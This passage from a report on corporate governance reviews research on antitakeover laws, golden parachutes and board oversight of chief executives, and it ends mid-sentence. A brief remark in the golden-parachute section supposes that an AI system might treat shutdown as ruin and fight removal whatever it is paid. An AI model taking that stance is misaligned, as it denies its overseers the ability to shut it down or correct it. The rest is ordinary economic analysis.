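Economists have therefore studied business combination laws, a form of protection that most companies did not choose for themselves. These US state laws delay a hostile buyer from merging with the target or selling the target's assets. The delay usually lasts three to five years after the buyer's stake passes a threshold, typically 10 to 20 percent. It does not apply if the target's board approved the deal before the buyer passed that threshold. Hostile buyers in the 1980s often borrowed heavily and planned to repay the debt by selling parts of the company. A buyer who had to wait five years to sell anything would struggle to find lenders.

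*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) lists 30 states that had a law by 1991, including New York from 1985 and Delaware from 1988. A state's law covers the companies incorporated there, wherever they operate. In the paper's example, two plants are in New York, but one belongs to a company incorporated in Delaware and the other to a company incorporated in California. Delaware's law protected only the managers of the first, while both plants faced the same local economy. If wages then rose by 5 percent at the first plant and 4 percent at the second, the estimated effect of the law would be 1 percent. Economists call this method difference in differences.

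The method would fail if companies obtained the laws because of their own prospects. In some states, one worried company pushed the law through. The insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's law, and executives of the bus company Greyhound largely wrote Arizona's. But these laws covered every company incorporated in the state, most of which had not asked for protection.

### The quiet life

Bertrand and Mullainathan matched census records of manufacturing plants to about 1,000 public companies and followed the plants from 1976 to 1995.

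| Outcome | Change after the law | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wages | +1.3% | – |
| White-collar wages in head offices and similar units | about +4% | – |
| Share of plants closed or sold each year | −2.5 points | 9% |
| Share of plants newly opened or bought each year | −1.9 points | 6.5% |
| Plant's productivity rank within its industry | −1.3 percentiles | – |
| Return on capital | −0.8 points | 21% |

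*Estimates by Bertrand and Mullainathan.*

Once a takeover became less likely, these managers opened fewer plants, and neither capital spending nor the overall size of their firms changed noticeably. This suggests they did not want to run larger companies. However, the number of office staff grew by roughly a tenth.

Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager wants a quiet life. Closing a plant means layoffs and arguments with unions, while opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting the balance of power among managers. Higher wages may reduce conflict with workers. In earlier work, the same economists found that chief executives' pay also rose at protected firms, especially those with no large shareholder on the board, so executives received some of the benefit as rents.

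Some of these results are firmer than others. The fall in return on capital shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.2 once the calculation allows large and small plants to follow different paths over time, while the fall in productivity hardly changes. The rise in production wages loses its statistical significance when the comparison includes only firms in states that passed a law at some point.

The result for new plants has a different weakness. In the year before a law passed, the firms it would cover were 1.7 percentage points more likely than usual to open or buy a plant. Bertrand and Mullainathan find this reassuring because the decline had not already begun. But firms may have opened or bought some plants earlier than planned, which would make the following years look worse. The decline was still there two or more years after the law, which is a rather long time for this to explain.

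Managers can enjoy a quiet life only if their company can survive it. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2009) examined the same laws and measured competition by summing the squares of firms' market shares. An industry with ten equal firms scores 0.1 and one with two equal firms scores 0.5, so a higher score means less competition. Return on assets, a measure of operating profit, fell by 0.6 percentage points on average after the laws, from a typical level of 7.4 percent. It fell by 1.5 points in the least competitive fifth of industries and by only 0.1 in the most competitive fifth. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose only where competition was weak.

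This pattern makes sense if competition can partly replace the threat of a hostile takeover. A manager who lets costs rise in a crowded industry may lose her job because the firm fails, even if the law shields her from hostile buyers. Some managers appear to have worried a great deal about this.

### Playing it safe

In *Playing it Safe?*, Gormley and Matsa used the same laws to test whether protected managers became more cautious. They followed public companies in every industry except regulated utilities from 1976 to 2006. In the paper's November 2014 version, the volatility of protected firms' shares fell by 2.3 percentage points, or about 5 percent, and their cash holdings rose by about 13 percent. Lower firm-specific risk accounted for almost nine-tenths of the fall in the variance of returns.

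A lazy manager could produce the same figures by starting fewer risky projects and letting cash pile up. But protected firms also made about 27 percent more acquisitions, which take work. This was only one extra acquisition a year for every 37 firms. Two-thirds of the extra acquisitions were in unrelated industries.

The purchases look like an attempt to reduce risk. Protected firms bought targets that were about 40 percent larger than other firms' targets and produced more cash for their size. They also paid with shares more often, which let them keep their cash. Investors disliked the deals, and the buyers' shares fell by an average of 1.2 percent, adjusted for market movements, over the three days around an announcement. Gormley and Matsa's published abstract (2016) likewise describes managers who take value-destroying actions to reduce volatility and the risk of distress.

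The extra acquisitions came mostly from firms with low cash flow, high debt or no dividends, which were most at risk of financial distress. Chief executives aged 55 or under each made 0.2 more diversifying acquisitions a year, while older ones showed no increase. Younger executives have more years of pay to lose, which is also why executives near retirement agree more readily to sell the company. If executives avoided ruin regardless of their circumstances, the increase would have been more even across firms and ages.

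The increase appeared only where managers owned more than the typical share of the company. This suggests risk aversion, as the same pattern did in the carcinogen study. But ownership data covered only about a third of the firms, and the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Managers who bought more firms kept their jobs longer. Among protected companies that survived for ten years, 53 percent changed chief executive in that time, and the rate was 8.3 percentage points lower at those that had increased their acquisitions after the law. This may be because the most entrenched executives felt freest to make acquisitions. Gormley and Matsa acknowledge this possibility, but point out that the acquiring firms were also 2.7 points less likely to disappear from the data, which entrenchment explains less easily.

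The quiet life and playing it safe seem to describe different managers. Return on assets fell by 2.3 points at protected firms with little debt, where managers could relax because their firms were in no danger. It did not fall at protected firms with a lot of debt, which made the extra acquisitions. Managers there worked to make their firms safer because the firms might fail.

The two accounts still conflict over whether firms acquire and diversify more. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no rise in diversification and a fall in the number of plants that firms bought, and Giroud and Mueller found no change in acquisitions or cash flow volatility. Gormley and Matsa trace the disagreement largely to statistical choices. For example, earlier researchers adjusted for firm size, which can hide an increase in acquisitions because a firm grows when it buys another. With the older method, the estimated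 increase in acquisitions is about half as large and no longer statistically significant.

Their objection to adjusting for size seems right. It doesn't fully explain why firms bought fewer plants, but the plant data covered only manufacturing, so the firms may have been buying other kinds of business.

### Caution in Delaware

A separate legal change in Delaware gives similar results. Court decisions there in 1995 gave boards more freedom to resist takeover bids. *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation* (Low, 2009) finds that managers then lowered their firms' risk by 6 percent, at a cost to shareholders. The decline was concentrated in firms where managers' pay gave them little reward for volatility. Companies later responded by giving managers stronger incentives to take risks.

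Low's result may well be compatible with Gormley and Matsa's finding that the extra acquisitions occurred where managers owned more of the firm, though the two seem to conflict. A large block of shares can make a manager more cautious, while options encourage her to take risks, and Low's result depends particularly on how much a rise in volatility would add to the chief executive's wealth.

### Why a safer job can make a manager more cautious

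A law that made managers' jobs safer seems to have made them more cautious, because it protected them from only one of two dangers. If managers avoid risk because they fear losing their jobs, we would expect safer jobs to make them bolder.

A hostile buyer looks for a company that would be worth more under different management. Before the antitakeover laws, wasteful caution made a takeover more likely because it lowered the share price. But caution also made bad results less likely, and financial distress usually follows bad results. The laws removed much of the penalty for caution, but managers still had reason to fear distress.

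Suppose a manager can choose a bold plan or a cautious one that earns less, and that she would lose her job if the firm fell into financial distress or was taken over. The figures are invented, and the two events never happen in the same year. The law cuts the risk of a takeover by three-quarters.

| Yearly chance of losing the job | Bold plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Through distress | 4% | 1% |
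| Through a takeover, before the law | 1% | 6% |
| **Total before the law** | **5%** | **7%** |
| Through a takeover, after the law | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| **Total after the law** | **4.25%** | **2.5%** |

The law makes her safer under either plan, but the cautious plan replaces the bold one as the better way to keep her job. The switch happens once the law removes more than 40 percent of the takeover danger. As with the threshold calculation, this holds for any manager who wants only to keep her job.

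The effect of job security depends on what it protects a manager from. Cziraki and Xu found that chief executives with longer employment contracts seem to take more risk. A long contract mainly helps an executive whose results have been bad, so it reduces the penalty for a gamble that fails, whereas a law that restricts takeovers reduces the penalty for missing good opportunities.

This explanation fits the extra acquisitions at firms close to distress, but nobody has observed the managers making the calculation. It also holds only if caution costs shareholders enough to attract a buyer. One acquisition that lowers the share price by 1.2 percent probably would not attract one, though a long series of them might.

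### Did the laws add any protection?

All the business combination studies assume that the laws made takeovers harder. Catan and Kahan (2014) dispute this in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, arguing that the laws did not materially improve companies' ability to resist because most already had access to a more powerful defence, the poison pill.

A pill stops the buyer before its stake is large enough to trigger the law's delay. If the buyer instead wins control of the board, the new directors can approve the purchase, so the law does not apply. The law would matter only if the board failed to use a pill. In a summary published under the same title, Kahan (2014) writes that the ways economists measure takeover protection "make little sense" from a legal perspective.

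Finance researchers accept part of this criticism. Karpoff and Wittry's *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018) agrees that the effect of a law depends on a company's other defences. But it doesn't accept that the laws added nothing, partly because managers and directors who use a poison pill can face consequences for doing so, while a state law protects them without their having to do anything.

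Studies that count takeovers disagree about whether state takeover laws reduced them. Bertrand and Mullainathan describe two such studies. Hackl and Testani (1988) found that takeover attempts rose about 48 percent less in states that had passed the laws, while Comment and Schwert (1995) found little evidence of fewer takeovers, although buyers paid higher premiums afterwards. Gormley and Matsa repeat a possible explanation for the second result. If protected managers waste more money, a buyer has more to gain by replacing them, so some buyers will pay the extra cost and the number of takeovers may hardly fall.

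Investors seem to have thought the laws mattered a little. Giroud and Mueller find that share prices fell by an average of 0.32 percent around the first newspaper reports of a law, and by 0.67 percent in the least competitive third of industries. These falls are smaller than their estimate for profits would suggest. Return on assets dropped from 7.4 percent to 6.8, a drop of about 8 percent. If that drop were permanent, it should have reduced the value of the firms by roughly as much, which is about 25 times the average fall in share prices.

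Investors may have expected the laws before the newspapers reported them, or underestimated what managers would do with their freedom. But they are unlikely to have missed nearly all of the damage. The profit estimates probably overstate the laws' effect, or else the losses did not last.

### Other laws and uneven timing

States changed several rules at about the same time. According to Karpoff and Wittry, the effect of a business combination law also depends on court decisions and on whether one of four other kinds of takeover law already covered the company. They are especially concerned about an earlier generation of state laws, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1982.

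Suppose a state had one of these early laws from 1976 to 1982 and passed a business combination law in 1986. Its companies were protected for most of the ten years before the new law, so a study that compares those years with the years after 1986 is mostly comparing protected firms with protected firms. Karpoff and Wittry warn that this mistake can reverse a study's conclusions.

The main findings seem to withstand this particular problem. Bertrand and Mullainathan repeated their analysis on only the years 1987 to 1995, well after the early laws had gone, and still found higher wages, fewer plants closed or opened, and lower productivity. Gormley and Matsa's results held when they added the adjustments that Karpoff and Wittry recommend, and when they excluded the 26 firms known to have lobbied for a law.

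A newer objection is that, because states acted at different times, the standard method sometimes compares newly protected firms with firms that gained protection earlier. Suppose each state's law raises wages by 1 percent a year for five years. In 1988, Delaware's new law and New York's earlier one would both be raising wages by 1 percent, so comparing companies in the two states would make Delaware's law appear to have no effect. If the effect of New York's law were fading instead, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of Delaware's.

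Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, retested the usual approach with current statistical methods and found little evidence of consistent effects, contrary to most published research. This is a strong reason not to treat the published numbers as settled, although Baker's study is still a working paper.

Flawed comparison groups may not fully explain the earlier results. The effects Bertrand and Mullainathan found on plant closures, wages and productivity grew over time, and flawed comparisons usually hide a growing effect. Newer methods discard those comparisons, but this leaves fewer firms to compare and can make the estimates less certain. So a failure to find consistent effects may mean that the laws did little or that the experiment was too small to detect their effects.

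About half of Gormley and Matsa's observations come from companies incorporated in Delaware, which all gained protection in the same year, so the experiment contains fewer independent tests than firms. When they left Delaware out, the estimated increases in cash and acquisitions barely changed. The estimated fall in share volatility stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant.

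### Which findings survive

The evidence that protection makes managers cautious is probably the strongest, because it doesn't come only from business combination laws. Low studied court decisions about how far a board could go in using its defences, so her result does not depend on whether those laws were redundant. But it comes from one event in one state, Delaware, and anything else that specifically affected companies there at that time could have influenced it.

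More studies support the quiet-life findings, but those studies share a weakness. Giroud and Mueller used different data than Bertrand and Mullainathan and also found higher wages, but both studies relied on the same 30 laws. If those laws barely changed the threat of a takeover, the agreement between the two studies adds little support. The difference between competitive and uncompetitive industries gives some reason to think the effect is real, since a rival explanation would have to account for that difference too.

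The sizes of the effects are much less certain than their direction. It would be unwise to tell a board that protection will lower its company's profitability by 0.6 points or increase its acquisitions by a quarter. But the evidence does give good reason to doubt that secure managers will become bolder, and that they will all try to build larger companies.

### When protection helps shareholders

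Protection can also raise the value of a firm. Karpoff surveys research on takeover defences and reports recent evidence that defences have both costs and benefits, which vary between firms and over a firm's life. That would help explain why earlier studies of defences such as staggered boards found mixed results.

Protecting managers from removal may help a company by making its promises easier to believe. Suppose a supplier must spend 10 on special equipment to make parts for a young company. The company promises to pay 13 for the parts, but a hostile buyer would force the price down to 4. If the supplier thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a takeover, it expects to receive only 9.4, so it refuses. If a staggered board cuts the chance to 20 percent, it expects 11.2 and buys the equipment. The parts are worth 20 to the company, so its shareholders gain at least 7. If the directors waste,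 say, 3 because they are more secure, the shareholders are still better off.

Later the company may no longer need such promises, perhaps because it can buy the parts from anyone. The benefit then disappears but the 3 in waste remains, so the staggered board that once raised the firm's value now lowers it. Economists call the idea behind the benefit bonding. *Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms* distinguishes firms where bonding may matter from firms where the quiet life is the bigger concern.

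Some theorists have suggested another benefit, that managers who don't fear a takeover can invest in long-term projects that the stock market undervalues. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no sign of this. If protected managers had been making investments that took time to pay off, productivity should have recovered after a few years, but it was lowest two or more years after the laws passed.

That evidence concerns the average firm, and it can't rule out gains at companies with valuable promises to keep. Business combination laws protected managers at almost every company incorporated in a state, including many where the protection only made managers more comfortable. Companies that choose to adopt a staggered board may have a better reason. But when such a company does well, it is hard to know whether the staggered board helped.

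## Does paying managers to leave reduce their resistance?

A golden parachute is severance pay promised to a chief executive if control of the company changes hands. Buyers more often acquire companies that promise one, probably in part because of the promise. It is less clear that shareholders gain, because these companies tend to sell for somewhat lower prices and their shares have done worse than those of other companies.

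### What it takes to make a manager leave

If a company wants to remove a manager whose job is worth 100 to her, she can fight to stay or leave in return for a payment. If she fights, she has a 50% chance of keeping the job and gets nothing if she loses.

Suppose a manager who fights removal has a 50% chance of getting 100 and otherwise gets nothing. If she is risk-neutral, she values the fight at 0.5 × 100 = 50 and leaves for any payment above that. If she is risk-averse and values money at its square root, the fight is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to her, the same as a certain payment of 25, so she leaves for anything above 25. If she looks only at the worst outcome, she compares the payment with nothing and leaves for any sum above zero. A manager who fears a bad outcome therefore costs less to buy out, provided that money makes removal less bad for her.

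No payment can persuade an agent to leave if it treats removal as ruin regardless of the amount, as an AI system might treat shutdown. Leaving makes removal certain, so such an agent would fight even if its chance of avoiding removal were one in a million.

These figures assume that the manager gives up the payment by fighting. A parachute usually pays a manager who loses her post after a takeover, even if she opposed the deal. She can therefore fight, keeping the post if she wins and collecting the money if she loses, so the payment has to match the full value of the post to remove her reason to fight.

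| Manager | Payment needed if fighting forfeits it | Payment needed if she also gets it after losing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50 | 100 |
| Risk-averse (square root) | 25 | 100 |
| Looks only at the worst outcome | Anything above 0 | 100 |
| Treats removal as ruin whatever she is paid | None | None |

*In the last column, the manager who looks only at the worst outcome has no preference between fighting and leaving for payments below 100.*

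In practice a fight also takes time and hurts her reputation, so less than 100 may be enough. If she values those losses at 10, an unconditional payment of 80 is enough, because fighting would give her only a 50 percent chance of gaining another 20. A manager who expects to lose also settles for less. If her chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 20 percent and she forfeits the payment by fighting, the risk-neutral manager leaves for 20 and the risk-averse one for 4.

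Buying out a manager can be cheap compared with what shareholders stand to gain. The 55-year-old chief executive in the earlier takeover example would have lost $4.0 million by accepting a bid that brought shareholders $120 million. A parachute worth slightly more than that loss would have changed her answer and cost about 3 percent of the shareholders' gain.

### Less reason to dig in, but a higher cost of dismissal

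Harry and Linda DeAngelo, two finance scholars, conjectured that golden parachutes make managers less eager to entrench themselves. In the example from the start of this report, a manager with 1 percent of the shares would have spent up to 425 of the company's money to cut her chance of dismissal by five percentage points. If severance raised the value to her of being dismissed from 25 to 80, she would spend no more than 150.

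But severance also makes a manager more expensive to dismiss. If a successor would earn the company 10 more than she would and her severance costs 15, a board that cares only about money keeps her. Severance therefore entrenches her by this report's definition, even though it makes her less inclined to resist.

A manager may put little effort into a long-term project if the board could fire her before it pays off. Graziano and Luporini describe Almazan and Suarez's (2003) argument that severance can help by making dismissal more costly and so less likely. In Almazan and Suarez's model, combining a weak board with high severance can be best for shareholders, because the company then needs to offer the manager less incentive pay.

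*Managerial turnover and entrenchment* finds a more mixed result. Severance can commit the board to being lenient, which encourages the first manager to work. But the best contract may make the board more or less willing to replace her, depending on what it can learn about her ability.

### Paying a chief executive to admit bad news

A board may not know that it should replace its chief executive, because she controls much of the information it sees. Inderst and Mueller (2010), in *CEO Replacement Under Private Information*, ask how a company can get her to leave when only she knows she is wrong for the job. Everyone in their model is risk-neutral, so she wants to keep the job for its pay rather than out of risk aversion.

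But the company must also give its chief executive a reason to work hard. In an invented example, she can enjoy $3 million of private benefits by shirking, but the company is then sure to do badly under her and she leaves with her severance. If she works hard, there is a 75% chance that she suits the company and stays, and a 25% chance that she leaves with her severance. If severance is $2 million, shirking is worth $5 million to her, so her pay for staying must average $6 million for hard work to be worth as much (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5).

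If the board raises severance to $3 million, it must also raise the manager's average pay for staying to $7 million to keep her from shirking. Each extra dollar of severance therefore costs the company a full dollar on average, even though it pays severance only a quarter of the time.

The form of her pay also matters. If she received a fixed $6 million for staying, she would never leave for $2 million in severance, however badly she suited the job. The company could instead offer a $10 million bonus if it does very well and nothing otherwise. An executive with a 60 percent chance of earning the bonus expects $6 million and stays, while one who knows her chance is only 10 percent expects $1 million and takes the severance. Inderst and Mueller conclude that the best way to get bad chief executives to quit may be to use steep incentive pay that makes staying unattractive to them, rather than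 just rewarding them for quitting.

Even under the best contract in this model, too few bad executives leave, because it is expensive to pay executives to tell the truth. *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (2019) finds that private information can also lead a company to dismiss its chief executive too often, because it would have to pay her too much to reveal that her project is an easy success. So a board can't determine from theory alone whether it is more likely to keep a bad executive or dismiss a good one.

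### Do parachutes lead to more sales?

Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2014), in *Golden Parachutes and the Wealth of Shareholders*, followed large American companies from 1990 to 2007, using a governance directory that covered 1,400 to 2,000 of them in each edition. Half had a golden parachute in 1990, and 78 percent did by 2006. In an average year, buyers acquired 5.2 percent of the companies with parachutes and 3.4 percent of those without.

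Some of this gap could be because parachutes are more common at smaller companies with low share prices relative to their assets, which also attract more bids. Bebchuk and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences and found that companies with parachutes were still about a third more likely to be acquired. They report that most earlier studies also found a positive relationship.

Lambert and Larcker (1985) had suggested two explanations for such a pattern. A parachute may make a manager more willing to sell, or a manager who privately expects a bid may ask for a parachute. If the second explanation fully explained the pattern, the relationship should be strongest just after a company adopts a parachute. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore compared parachutes less than two to three years old with older ones. Both were associated with more acquisitions, and the difference between them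 was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that managers aren't just anticipating bids, at least in the short run. It doesn't rule out slower causes. A company in a shrinking industry could remain a likely target for a decade, and its executives might get parachutes early and keep them. But the simplest reading is that some managers sell because they lose less from the sale, as they would if they were protecting rents or were averse to risk.

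The same data offer less support for the DeAngelos' conjecture that parachutes reduce the demand for entrenchment. Of the companies with parachutes, 65 percent also had a poison pill, against 34 percent of the others, and companies with parachutes were more likely to have a staggered board. If the conjecture were right, we might expect them to have fewer other defences. These figures don't refute it, because companies that expect a hostile bid may adopt every kind of protection at once, but they do suggest that companies rarely give up their defences in return for a parachute.

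### Do shareholders get a worse deal?

Bebchuk and colleagues found that buyers paid premiums about 4 percentage points lower for companies with parachutes. But they report that Machlin, Choe and Miles (1993) found higher premiums where parachutes were larger, and that Sokolyk (2011) found no significant relationship. In *On the Importance of Golden Parachutes*, Fich, Tran and Walkling (2014) start from the problem that a chief executive's gain from a deal may not make up for the future pay she loses with her job. Their results on premiums agree with those of Bebchuk and colleagues.

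The average premium can fall without any shareholder receiving less. If three companies without parachutes sell at a 40 percent premium, and parachutes lead two more to accept 20 percent, the average falls to 32 percent. The shareholders of the last two are better off if their companies were worth less than the offer. But a manager with a large parachute also has less reason to bargain, because she will gain from the deal at almost any price. Both effects lower the average, so a lower average alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

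The timing of the promise may matter. Bebchuk and colleagues point out that an executive whose parachute is already in her contract doesn't need to accept a lower premium in return for a special bonus, as some executives in Hartzell and colleagues' study may have done.

Before a bid arrives, shareholders should care about the chance of a sale multiplied by the premium. If the premium were 35 percent without a parachute and 31 percent with one, the yearly acquisition rates above would give expected premiums of about 1.2 and 1.6 percent of the company's value, respectively. Bebchuk and colleagues estimate the gain from a parachute at 0.36 percentage points a year.

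Nevertheless, from 1993 to 2005, shares of companies that had kept a parachute for several years returned 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year less, after adjusting for risk, than shares of companies that had gone without one for as long. Including acquired companies, whose shareholders received takeover premiums, narrowed the gap by only about 15 percent.

Bebchuk and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A manager who no longer fears a takeover may put less effort into running the company. Or she may sell the company although she privately knows it would be worth more if it stayed independent, so even a sale at a good premium can be a mistake.

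We can't safely blame the parachutes for most of this loss. Companies that were about to adopt one were already lagging behind the rest by 4.1 to 6.9 percent a year, at least as much as the later shortfall, so the same problems may have continued. If parachutes reduced a company's value, we would also expect its shares to fall once, when investors learned of them, and then to earn normal returns. For parachutes to cause poor returns year after year, investors would have to keep underestimating the damage. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that part of the decline reflects which companies adopt parachutes, and that some kinds of parachute may benefit shareholders.

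Payments may also have grown so large that managers are now too willing to sell. *Too Many Mergers* (2025) argues that companies introduced parachutes in the 1980s to overcome managers' hostility to good bids, and that the shift towards paying executives in shares has since made parachutes much more lucrative. A chief executive may now want her company to become a takeover target. In the calculation above, the company would be paying her 200 to give up a post worth 100. She won't resist removal, but shareholders can no longer trust her to refuse a bad offer.

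### Severance, contract length and risk

Severance should also make a risk-averse manager bolder while she is still in the job, as it did in the example that opened this report. Rau and Xu (2013) studied severance that companies promise in advance and found that it insures managers against losing the value of their skills and compensates them for taking risks.

A long employment contract can work in much the same way. Vladimirov notes in *Contract Length and Severance Pay* that renewable fixed-term contracts are widespread in executive pay. If such a contract guarantees $1 million a year for five years whether or not the executive stays, an executive dismissed after one year is owed $4 million, while one dismissed after four years is owed only $1 million. Her protection shrinks as the contract runs, so she has most reason to be cautious, and to resist dismissal, in the final year. But the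 company can then remove her cheaply by letting the contract run out.

Cziraki and Xu's finding on contracts and volatility fits this account. Even if the contracts make executives bolder, that doesn't show they leave more willingly. A manager might take more risks because she has a safety net and still fight hard to keep a job that pays better.

The evidence that money reduces resistance comes mostly from takeovers, where sales are public and researchers can count them. It is much harder to observe whether severance persuades a chief executive to leave without resisting when her own board wants to remove her.

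### Does this reward failure?

*Golden Handshakes* gives an example of the kind of severance pay that angers shareholders. Procter & Gamble paid its chief executive, Jager, $9.5 million when he left after 18 months in which the share price fell sharply. In return, he agreed to do consulting work and not to compete with the company. At the next year's annual meeting, a shareholder resolution called the package "obscene" and proposed a ban on severance agreements.

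The objection has some force even if no board is corrupt or weak. Suppose a manager's post is worth 100 to her, and working hard raises her chance of keeping it from 60 percent to 90. Without severance, working hard is worth 30 to her. With severance of 50, she loses only 50 if she is removed, so working hard is worth only 15. If she would give up 20 to avoid the hard work, she will do it without severance and shirk with it. Inderst and Mueller's answer is to raise her pay for staying as well, but this makes the arrangement more expensive.

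Casamatta and Guembel (2004) argue in *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment* that the payment can still be worth making. A manager damages her reputation by admitting that her strategy has failed, so she may keep quiet and let the company go on wasting money. Severance compensates her for that damage if she admits the failure.

Suppose half of all managers choose good strategies, and a good strategy produces a good year 60 percent of the time while a bad one never does. After two bad years, outsiders would still see a 14 percent chance that the manager's strategy was good. If she admits after the first year that it was bad, that chance falls to zero. If her reputation is worth $10 million multiplied by the chance that she is a good manager, the admission costs her about $1.4 million. The company has to offer her at least that much to admit it, and should if stopping the strategy a year early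 saves more.

Casamatta and Guembel's theory predicts that companies paying generous severance will sell or close more of their businesses afterwards, because they would be acting on the information the severance bought. They cite research by Denis and Denis showing that companies cut assets, jobs and investment after forced resignations. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the cuts were larger where severance was higher, which would be stronger evidence.

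This defence works best for severance that the company promises in advance. Once a bad chief executive is refusing to go, a board may want to add to the agreed sum to be rid of her. In Inderst and Müller's 2009 working paper, shareholders would do better if the board could not do this, because an executive who expects the extra money has less reason to work hard. A payment added at departure is therefore harder to justify than the same sum in her original contract, unless the company gets something in return, such as a promise not to join a competitor.

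### Votes and taxes in the United States

Shareholders can object to a golden parachute but usually can't stop it. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a public company that asks its shareholders to approve a merger must generally also hold a separate vote on the parachutes, unless an earlier vote on executive pay already covered them. The vote is advisory, so the company can make the payments even if shareholders reject them.

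*Golden Parachutes and the Limits of Shareholder Voting* (Choi, Lund and Schonlau, 2020) concludes that shareholder votes on golden parachutes probably do little to control the payments. When companies amended parachutes shortly before a vote, the payments tended to grow. One reason may be that directors risk little by losing the vote. After an ordinary vote on executive pay, shareholders can punish directors at the next election, but a company that is about to be sold may never hold another election.

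Federal tax law penalizes large golden parachutes but doesn't ban them. Sections 280G and 4999 of the tax code apply if payments tied to a change of control reach three times the executive's average yearly pay over the previous five years. The executive then owes an extra 20 percent tax on the part of the payments above one year's average pay, and the company can't deduct that part from its taxable profits.

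The 55-year-old chief executive who needed $4.0 million to accept a takeover earned $520,000 a year. Her company could pay her just under $1.56 million without triggering the tax, which is too little to change her mind. Above that, she would owe the extra 20 percent as well as income tax on the full payment. At the top federal income tax rate of 37 percent, the company would have to pay about $5.6 million to leave her as well off as $4.0 million would without the extra tax. The lost deduction would cost the company about another $1.1 million. The total of $6.7 million is still less than 6 percent of the $120 million that shareholders would gain from the sale. The tax therefore makes buying out a reluctant manager more expensive, but rarely too expensive when the bid is good.

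## How do boards keep the power to remove a manager?

A board can dismiss a chief executive only if its members are willing to, and a successful chief executive gradually gains a say over who those members are. Boards seem slower to replace managers than shareholders would like, though they probably remove them more often than counts of firings suggest. Boards can protect their power to remove a manager by making the company less dependent on one person and by making departures routine. Giving the manager more shares is less reliable, because shares also give her votes.

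### How a chief executive wins over her board

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, explain why sensible directors might give up some of their independence. The directors and the chief executive negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacancies on the board. Her bargaining power comes from how much better she seems than any potential successor. If she has done exceptionally well, the directors may accept a new director who is friendly to her to keep her happy.

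In a hypothetical example, a chief executive is worth either 10 more or 10 less to the company than a successor, and the directors can investigate to find out which. If they think both are equally likely, an investigation is worth 5, because half the time it saves the company from a loss of 10. After several good years they may be 90 percent sure of her, and an investigation is then worth only 1. If the directors dislike investigating as much as they would dislike the company losing 2, they will investigate in the first case but not in the second.

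So far this serves shareholders fairly well. But suppose she used her good years to bring friends onto the board, and they dislike questioning her as much as they would dislike a loss of 6. If her results then worsen and the odds return to even, the board won't investigate, although the company would gain 5 if it did.

The model predicts that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive stays. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017) tests this on American companies from 1918 to 2011, covering more than 11,000 changes of chief executive. The share of independent directors fell by 0.15 percentage points with each extra year a chief executive stayed. Over ten years that is 1.5 points, or about a seventh of one seat on a board of ten. If long-serving chief executives do capture their boards, they mostly don't do it by filling them with insiders.

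In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) call a director co-opted if she joined the board after the chief executive took office, since the chief executive probably had a say in choosing her. In their data on large and mid-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010, 47 percent of the average board was co-opted. When that share was one standard deviation higher, the link between poor results and the chief executive's dismissal was about two-thirds weaker. Co-opted directors behaved as if they weren't independent even when they met the usual definition of independence. Boards monitored the chief executive more closely when more of their directors were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office.

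### Does independence make a board readier to dismiss?

*Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) cites *Outside directors and CEO turnover* (Weisbach, 1988) as evidence that chief executives are more likely to leave after poor results, and that this link is stronger at companies with more independent boards. Yet the 2003 paper, a survey of the research, finds no relationship between the proportion of outside directors and company performance.

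Both findings can be true. Dismissals are rare, so even a board that handles them well may not noticeably change average profits. Companies also tend to add independent directors after doing badly, which makes independence look less useful than it is.

It matters whether independent directors join the board before or after the chief executive takes office. After 2002, American stock exchanges required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Coles and colleagues point out that companies without that majority had to appoint new directors under the sitting chief executive. A reform meant to strengthen boards therefore made them more co-opted, meaning that more of their directors had joined under the current chief executive. They used this change to test whether co-option itself weakens oversight, and the results mostly agreed with their earlier ones. Graham found that boards'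 slow loss of independence stopped after the reforms, but that long-serving chief executives became more likely to be promoted to chair of the board.

### How reluctant are boards?

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, inferred how reluctant directors are to fire chief executives from how rarely they do it. In his model, directors learn about a chief executive's ability over time and weigh the likely gain from a successor against the cost of dismissal. Fewer firings therefore imply a higher perceived cost. He concluded that the average board acts as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million, and that most of this reflects entrenchment rather than a real cost.

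In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Lucian Taylor put the average cost of firing a chief executive at about $1.3 billion. About $300 million of that was real, including severance, search fees and disruption. The other $1 billion was the dollar equivalent of what directors feel but shareholders don't, such as the stress of the change or the loss of a friend. Without that $1 billion, he estimated, boards of S&P 500 companies would fire 13 percent of their chief executives each year instead of 2 percent, and shareholder value would rise by 3 percent.

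The gap between $200 million and $1.3 billion is a reason not to rely on either number. Taylor also found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500, and less after 1990 than before. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, estimates that switching chief executives costs the median firm 20 percent of its annual earnings, so some of boards' reluctance to do it may be sensible.

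Taylor's estimate also depends on correctly identifying who was fired. Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, avoid that problem by counting every departure that would not have happened if the company had done well. In the March 2020 version, 7.7 percent of chief executives left each year at companies in the top tenth for share performance, against 18.7 percent in the bottom tenth. If departures at the top have nothing to do with poor results, then about 12 percent of chief executives in the bottom tenth left because of their results:

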